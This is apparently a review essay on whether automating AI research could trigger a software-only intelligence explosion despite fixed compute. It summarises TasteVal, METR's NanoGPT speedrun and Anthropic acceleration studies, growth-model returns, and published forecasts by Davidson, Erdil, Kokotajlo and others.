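TasteVal has eight new tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI system under test acts as the Researcher and describes each experiment in words. A second system, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports back, which separates judgment from programming skill. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and 120 hours of real time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits with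 the same coding assistant. The best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

The main measure is how much experimental compute a model needs to match the expert's result, or how much the expert needs to match the model's. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, using compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this ratio has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

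TasteVal held compute fixed, which makes it more relevant to the dispute than most evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn define taste so that doubling a researcher's taste is worth as much as doubling the chips. If the result carried over to a frontier lab, the maximum speed at ρ = −0.4 would rise from about 6 to about 13, and it would keep rising as long as AI judgment kept improving.

One of their side experiments tests the skeptics' premise almost directly. They held the chips for experiments constant and made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, think more. Its efficiency rose with each increase in thinking. In the last step, they did not let the model sit idle between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) or the current experiment had finished. Its efficiency rose by 38%, for 53% more total cost, although the interval for the efficiency ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes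 1, which means no improvement. The model now often wrote down numerical predictions before an experiment and conditions for stopping it early, as Davidson had imagined abundant researchers would.

In the standard tests, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely stopped an experiment early, and when it did, the reason was usually a software fault. It also seldom repeated an experiment to measure how much the result varied by chance. The best human experts measured that variation first and ignored later improvements too small to distinguish from it. Current models therefore miss some of the savings on Davidson's list.

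Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether models can predict results well enough to skip experiments. They gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier scores from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the next score. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score will not change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the present trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. Progress on this test has been steady, without the recent acceleration in the main measure.

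Several things limit what TasteVal implies for a frontier lab:

- **Scale.** One H100 is a minute fraction of what a frontier lab uses, and the tasks usually return a score within ten minutes. Nothing in the test resembles checking whether an idea still works in a training run that takes months.
- **Clear goals.** When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had worked with the scores visible, so the lower figure understates how the model compares with people under the same conditions.
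- **Thinking is free.** The 40 hours do not include the chips that run the AI researcher. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which the H100 accounts for at most $100, so running the AI systems cost more than running the experiments. A lab with a fixed number of chips would have to find compute for both.
- **Speed against final results.** The quality of the final solution, ignoring how quickly a model reached it, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

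None of the 540 classified AI solutions contained a major component that was new to the literature. The human solutions didn't either, so this is weak evidence that people have an advantage. It does mean that the benchmark has so far measured skill at combining and adjusting known methods, which leaves Davidson's hope for much better ideas untested.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In that model, self-sustaining progress requires productivity gains of 15% per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but reported gains are about 9%. Improving taste also makes experimental compute about 15% more productive with each point. With that effect included, progress would sustain itself if AI ran the whole lab, over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider likely for the returns to better researchers. If people still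 received a third of research spending, progress could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30%, and Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at about twice that. These results assume that judgment improves as fast on frontier research as it does on one chip.

### AI agents on a heavily optimized problem

METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun gives a less favorable picture of automated researchers. The speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes in April 2026. In an April 2026 entry in its *Notes*, METR classified contributions from both people and AI agents to see what the contest could show about AI research more generally. Many early records used ideas from elsewhere, while later ones increasingly relied on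 new inventions.

METR then let six AI models try to improve on a record from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, with constant access to 32 H100s. METR calculated an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which people become a better value than the AI agent. It was about $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. Over their full runs, these two models made training only about 1.5% and 1% faster, respectively, and two older models found no speedup that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer considered about 70% of the two best models' ideas usable but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

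The same Opus 4.8 scored 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human experts. It probably did better there because TasteVal's tasks were new and easy improvements remained, while dozens of people had already worked on NanoGPT. An AI lab's own training methods are more like NanoGPT in this respect. This could partly support the skeptics, but the agents had plenty of compute and lacked ideas. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thought the agents used the chips inefficiently.

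Compute was not the main constraint for the human contributors either. Two of them, who together set 25 records, each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." They estimated that six of the records took an average of 24 hours of work each. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, labor cost $3,600 per record, compared with about $280 for chips. Compute was around 7% of the total cost, a tenth of the share Ho and Whitfill guess for AI labs.

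METR did not hold compute fixed. The agents could divide their money between thinking and experiments, and the model takes less than two minutes to train, so the study cannot show what a shortage of chips would do. But it suggests that compute matters much less when experiments are tiny, so results from small problems may understate a frontier lab's shortage.

### Acceleration inside Anthropic

The only measurement at the scale of a whole frontier lab comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on staff, training compute and models, including unreleased ones, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.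 Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from other labs reduced the estimate to 1.4 times.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The bottleneck finding is the most relevant to this dispute, but outsiders cannot check it. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the removed material included the bottleneck analysis.

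Anthropic's supply of chips was not fixed during this period. Even if its *training* compute did not grow faster, its compute for experiments may have. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. Using Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share of the acceleration falls below half. If labor and research compute grew by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of their joint effect on a logarithmic scale. A lab with a fixed number of chips would therefore get only 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%.

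The timing has another possible explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* observes that OpenAI's progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Anthropic's progress did not speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic was benefiting late from the same one-time advance. METR itself thought that factors other than AI assistance had probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they did afterward.

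Even if AI labor caused the whole speedup with no additional chips, we could not infer the maximum speed from a doubling. With equal weights on labor and compute, progress doubles when labor rises fourfold under Cobb-Douglas, 4.5-fold at ρ = −0.2 and 5.2-fold at ρ = −0.4. Nobody can measure the effective labor of Anthropic's AI systems precisely enough to distinguish these cases. A fivefold or tenfold speedup on a nearly constant supply of chips would be much more informative, because the skeptics' figures imply that such a speedup is barely possible or impossible.

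### More AI researchers or more capable ones

Tadepalli also addresses the quality of labor in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Standard growth models add up all research effort into a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and distinguishes improvements in *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from improvements in *efficiency*, how much work it gets from a given amount of compute on the tasks it can do.

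An explosion requires both to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, AI systems do their own tasks ever more cheaply while the tasks that still need people hold up everything else. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks, without gaining any additional AI labor. In the model, each kind of improvement has its own returns to research, and both returns must exceed 1:

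r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = g_α / [(1 − σ) × g_R]

Here g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency, g_α is the rate at which the share of tasks needing people shrinks, g_R is the growth rate of research labor, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

For efficiency, Tadepalli gets a growth rate of 0.92 a year by combining several estimates, giving priority to one based on the falling cost of running models. Staff numbers at frontier labs grew at 0.86, so the returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks that AI systems can complete half the time, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In Tadepalli's calibration, each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that people still do. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend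 due to larger training runs and gets returns of 3.45.

When Tadepalli varied the inputs over their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of simulations. That figure depends on how wide a range one chooses for each input, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of simulations. In this model, AI systems gain the ability to do more kinds of research quickly enough, but a fixed number of chips may not supply enough of their labor.

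Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, not the compute used for experiments. Including experiments greatly lowers the returns to efficiency. Suppose research follows a Cobb-Douglas function in which research compute has a weight of 0.67 and historically grew at 1.3 a year, as Ho and Whitfill estimate. If the supply of chips then stops growing, the returns fall from 1.07 to about 0.26. With the weight of 0.45 from Greenblatt's formula, they fall to about 0.48. Steady gains in research judgment would raise both figures by making each experiment worth more, but so far only TasteVal has measured such gains with compute held fixed, and it did so on a single chip.

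## What each side concedes and what it now forecasts

Erdil and Barnett's essay for Epoch AI and Davidson's reply for Forethought differ more in their arguments than in their conclusions. Erdil and Barnett wrote that people should treat a software-only singularity as unlikely by default. Davidson put the chance of one at 10% to 40%, which most people would also call unlikely, and found it hard to tell whether the two sides disagreed about the conclusion.

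### What each side gave up

Erdil and Barnett conceded that the odds of a software intelligence explosion would be near even if researchers' effort were the only input, so their skepticism depends heavily on the compute bottleneck. They also conceded that their evidence for the bottleneck was too weak to rule out an elasticity of substitution of 1 or more between compute and research effort.

Davidson made the opposite concession about ρ, saying that the value of 0 in the earlier report with Eth was "likely a bit too high". Davidson thought a compute shortage could well stop an explosion after software had improved by a few orders of magnitude, or perhaps much sooner or much later.

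Whitfill and Wu conceded points to both sides. They initially preferred the near-frontier model, which is unfavorable to an explosion, and then accepted that complementarity would matter far less in their raw-compute model if experiments needed less compute. Their data made them only modestly more confident that compute could be a major bottleneck, and they did not estimate the probability of an explosion.

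Greenblatt, who rejected the CES formula, still found a cap on useful labor alone somewhat plausible.

Both sides accept that compute matters, and neither claims to have shown that an explosion is impossible. They disagree about how far software could improve before a shortage of chips stopped it.

### How much progress counts as an explosion

Davidson's 10% to 40% estimate is for at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year, without more hardware. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, so a lab that doubles its training efficiency doubles its effective compute. Erdil and Barnett had predicted that an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. A thousandfold improvement in a year would prove them wrong but would still be too small for Davidson to count as an explosion.

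Greenblatt put the chance that a software-only singularity is feasible at roughly 50%. Greenblatt defined this as a gain of more than 500-fold in effective compute above the existing trend (about five years of algorithmic progress), with no time limit. Davidson's threshold is 200 times higher and must be reached within a year, so one person could hold both forecasts without contradiction.

Greenblatt's forecast came with the rough calculation that another participant corrected to 0.9, just below the level an explosion requires. That calculation treats a doubling of training efficiency as a doubling of AI labor. After a comment from Davidson, Greenblatt came to think that labor rises with roughly the square of efficiency, because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper to run. This doubles the result to about 1.8. So the correction alone does not undermine the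 forecast, but the squared relationship rests on the same thin evidence Davidson used to double r from 1.4 to 2.8.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulations

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden simulated what happens after AI takes over AI research. They start with a system that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies labor by 900. The supply of chips stays fixed.

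They gave about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. They put the chances of the same amounts of progress happening within four months at about 40% and 10%.

A "year of progress" means a typical recent year, in which better software and more chips together raised effective compute about tenfold. Davidson's earlier threshold of five orders of magnitude therefore equals five years of progress in one year. The 10% to 40% probability for that threshold is about what one would expect, given 60% for three years of progress and 20% for ten.

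Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as usual. They assumed that automation would immediately speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Five AI researchers they cite guessed that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average of 5, which implies about 10 for software. A Cobb-Douglas calculation gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy discoveries.

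Whether the speedup lasts depends on the returns to research. In the simulations, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. Here r is the returns to research, already reduced to account for fixed compute, and p, with a median of 0.3, measures how much extra researchers working in parallel raise the pace. Davidson and Houlden drew r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, so progress at first accelerates in about 60% of cases. Their August range leaves much more room for doubt than Davidson did in April, when he called the returns "comfortably" high enough for an explosion if ρ was 0.

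At the median values, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last, so progress barely accelerates. Most of the gain comes from the initial speedup. Davidson and Houlden assume that software, by their measure, has recently doubled every three months, so an eightfold speedup means a doubling every 11 days. If that pace held steady, a year would bring four years of progress. But if r were 0.6, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, and the year would bring only about a year and a half of progress.

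They also had to guess how far software can improve, and put the limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first fully automated researchers. As software approaches that limit, r falls to zero. Part of this estimate comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the human brain, which has perhaps 10^14 connections but receives far less data than the rule recommends. In notes to Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), Davidson's colleague James Tillman doubts this reasoning because it implies that the ideal brain would be the size of a honeybee's and learn for a million years.

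The assumption most relevant to the compute dispute is that the elasticity of substitution is 1. With equal weights and no reduction in the compute that experiments need, ρ = −0.4 would cap overall progress at just under three years per year. That would rule out three years of progress in one year, which Davidson and Houlden consider more likely than not. At ρ = −0.2, three years of progress in one would be well within reach, but ten would require software to improve 20 times as fast as usual, which takes about 100,000 times today's labor.

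### The AI Futures model

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), released in December by Lifland, Kokotajlo and others, replaced the models behind *AI 2027*. The earlier timelines model had treated labor as the only input to software progress. Including experiment compute as an input moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder about a year later. This and several other changes together moved the forecast three to five years later.

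In the new model, automating more coding helps less and less because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. The fastest explosions therefore usually depend on better research taste. Lifland and Kokotajlo ask whether improvements in taste alone, without more chips or better coding, would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. With median values, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the *AI 2027* model. These results depend on guesses about how quickly taste improves, which were made before TasteVal measured it.

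Lifland gives a 30% chance that AI will go from fully automating coding to superintelligence within one year, and 60% within three, compared with the model's own figures of 26% and 43%. Unlike Davidson and Houlden, Lifland allows the supply of chips to grow. Lifland raised the three-year figure mainly because AI might speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland also expects labs with abundant AI labor to move toward research that needs less compute, as Davidson had argued.

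### Erdil and Kokotajlo in November 2026

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. Erdil described a software-only singularity as a feedback loop that continues for many orders of magnitude on fixed compute and produces about ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10% to 20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Kokotajlo also thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. In the introduction, Patel describes the disagreement as being about whether AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, a different event with an earlier deadline.

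| Forecast | Event | Starting point | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, early 2025 | More than 500-fold gain in effective compute above trend | Automated AI research | about 50% |
| Davidson for Forethought, April 2025 | At least 100,000-fold gain in under a year, fixed chips | Automated AI research | 10–40% |
| Davidson and Houlden for Forethought, August 2025 | More than 3 years of progress in under a year, fixed chips | Automated AI research | about 60% |
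| Davidson and Houlden | More than 10 years of progress in under a year, fixed chips | Automated AI research | about 20% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Superintelligence within one year, growing chips | Automated coding | 30% |
| Lifland | Superintelligence within three years, growing chips | Automated coding | 60% |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Roughly 10 years of progress in six months, fixed chips | Now, with a three-year deadline | 10–20% |
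| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | The same | Now, with a three-year deadline | over 50% |

Erdil's figure is closer to Davidson and Houlden's than it looks. They put the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one year at about 20%, and into four months at about 10%, so their estimate for six months would fall in between. But they assume that AI has already automated AI research, whereas Erdil's figure has to include the chance that this happens in time. If Erdil thought automation by late 2029 was 50% likely, the chance of an explosion given automation would be 20% to 40%. These were loose, spoken estimates, but Erdil no longer seems more skeptical than Davidson on this question.

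The estimate is also hard to reconcile with an elasticity of 0.7. Ten years of progress in six months would require software to improve about 40 times as fast as usual. With equal weights and no reduction in the compute each experiment needs, that is impossible at any elasticity below about 0.84.

Erdil still expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo does, with a median forecast of 2040. In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that artificial general intelligence would take another three decades. Some recent evidence favors a longer wait. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This result is better evidence about when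 AI might automate research than about how a fixed supply of chips would affect progress afterward.

### Davidson's latest position

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed led Davidson to revise several views within a month. On 12 November, Davidson wrote in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that the speedup ruled out strong bottleneck views held by some economists. In a version published six days later, Davidson wrote only that it counted against the most extreme view, in which extra labor barely helps unless compute also grows faster. The weaker claim is the right one, because a doubling is possible even at ρ = −0.4.

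Davidson now thinks that gains in AI capability add much more research labor than expected, which makes an explosion more likely. But Davidson's view on whether extra labor can overcome a shortage of compute has changed only slightly. Davidson calls compute bottlenecks "still very plausible" and thinks the question "could still go either way".

On 26 November, Davidson (2026) accepted in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that algorithms whose benefits grow with scale have inflated estimates of algorithmic progress, and therefore of r. Davidson expects the effect to be small because companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months or a year earlier, and training runs do not grow much in that time.

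In an invented example, a company's 2026 algorithms are about 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 algorithms on a 2026-sized training run, but only 2.5 times as efficient on a 2025-sized one. Using the smaller figure lowers r by about a quarter. This matters when r is close to 1, since it would reduce an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9. But Davidson and Houlden had already cut their estimate by 44% for the same reason, so if the example is realistic, they cut it too much.

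Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements needed to check this. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* lists other evidence that an explosion is more likely, including progress that keeps accelerating after chip production nears its capacity and a continued flow of important algorithms from universities and Chinese companies with few chips. A commenter replied that progress by human researchers may reveal little about AI systems that can do kinds of thinking people cannot scale up, and that the lack of an explosion at one level of ability would not rule one out at the next.

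### Faster progress without an explosion

Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* is meant to show that progress can become much faster without continuing to accelerate, a point its introduction credits to Greenblatt. The calculator assumes that compute keeps growing at a constant percentage rate after automation. A company's human staff can grow only as fast as it can hire, but its AI workforce grows with both the number of chips and software efficiency.

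Ho and Whitfill's figures give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Under Cobb-Douglas, if the effective returns are below 1, software progress after automation settles at a growth rate of

g_A = r × g_K / [1 − (1 − s) × r]

Here g_K is the growth rate of compute and s is its weight in research. With r at 0.96, s at 0.67 and compute growing at 1.3 a year, software would improve about sixfold a year, compared with threefold before automation. With Greenblatt's lower s of 0.4, r becomes 1.07 and software would improve almost 50-fold a year. Neither case is an explosion, because the growth rate stays constant.

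Erdil and Barnett wrote that automating AI research alone probably would not dramatically accelerate AI progress. But their own elasticity of 0.7, which with equal weights implies a maximum speed of 5, is compatible with a large temporary speedup. How long the speedup lasts depends on the supply of chips, because in the formula g_A falls to zero if g_K does. Rapid progress would gradually fade at a lab with a fixed number of chips but could continue at one that kept adding them.
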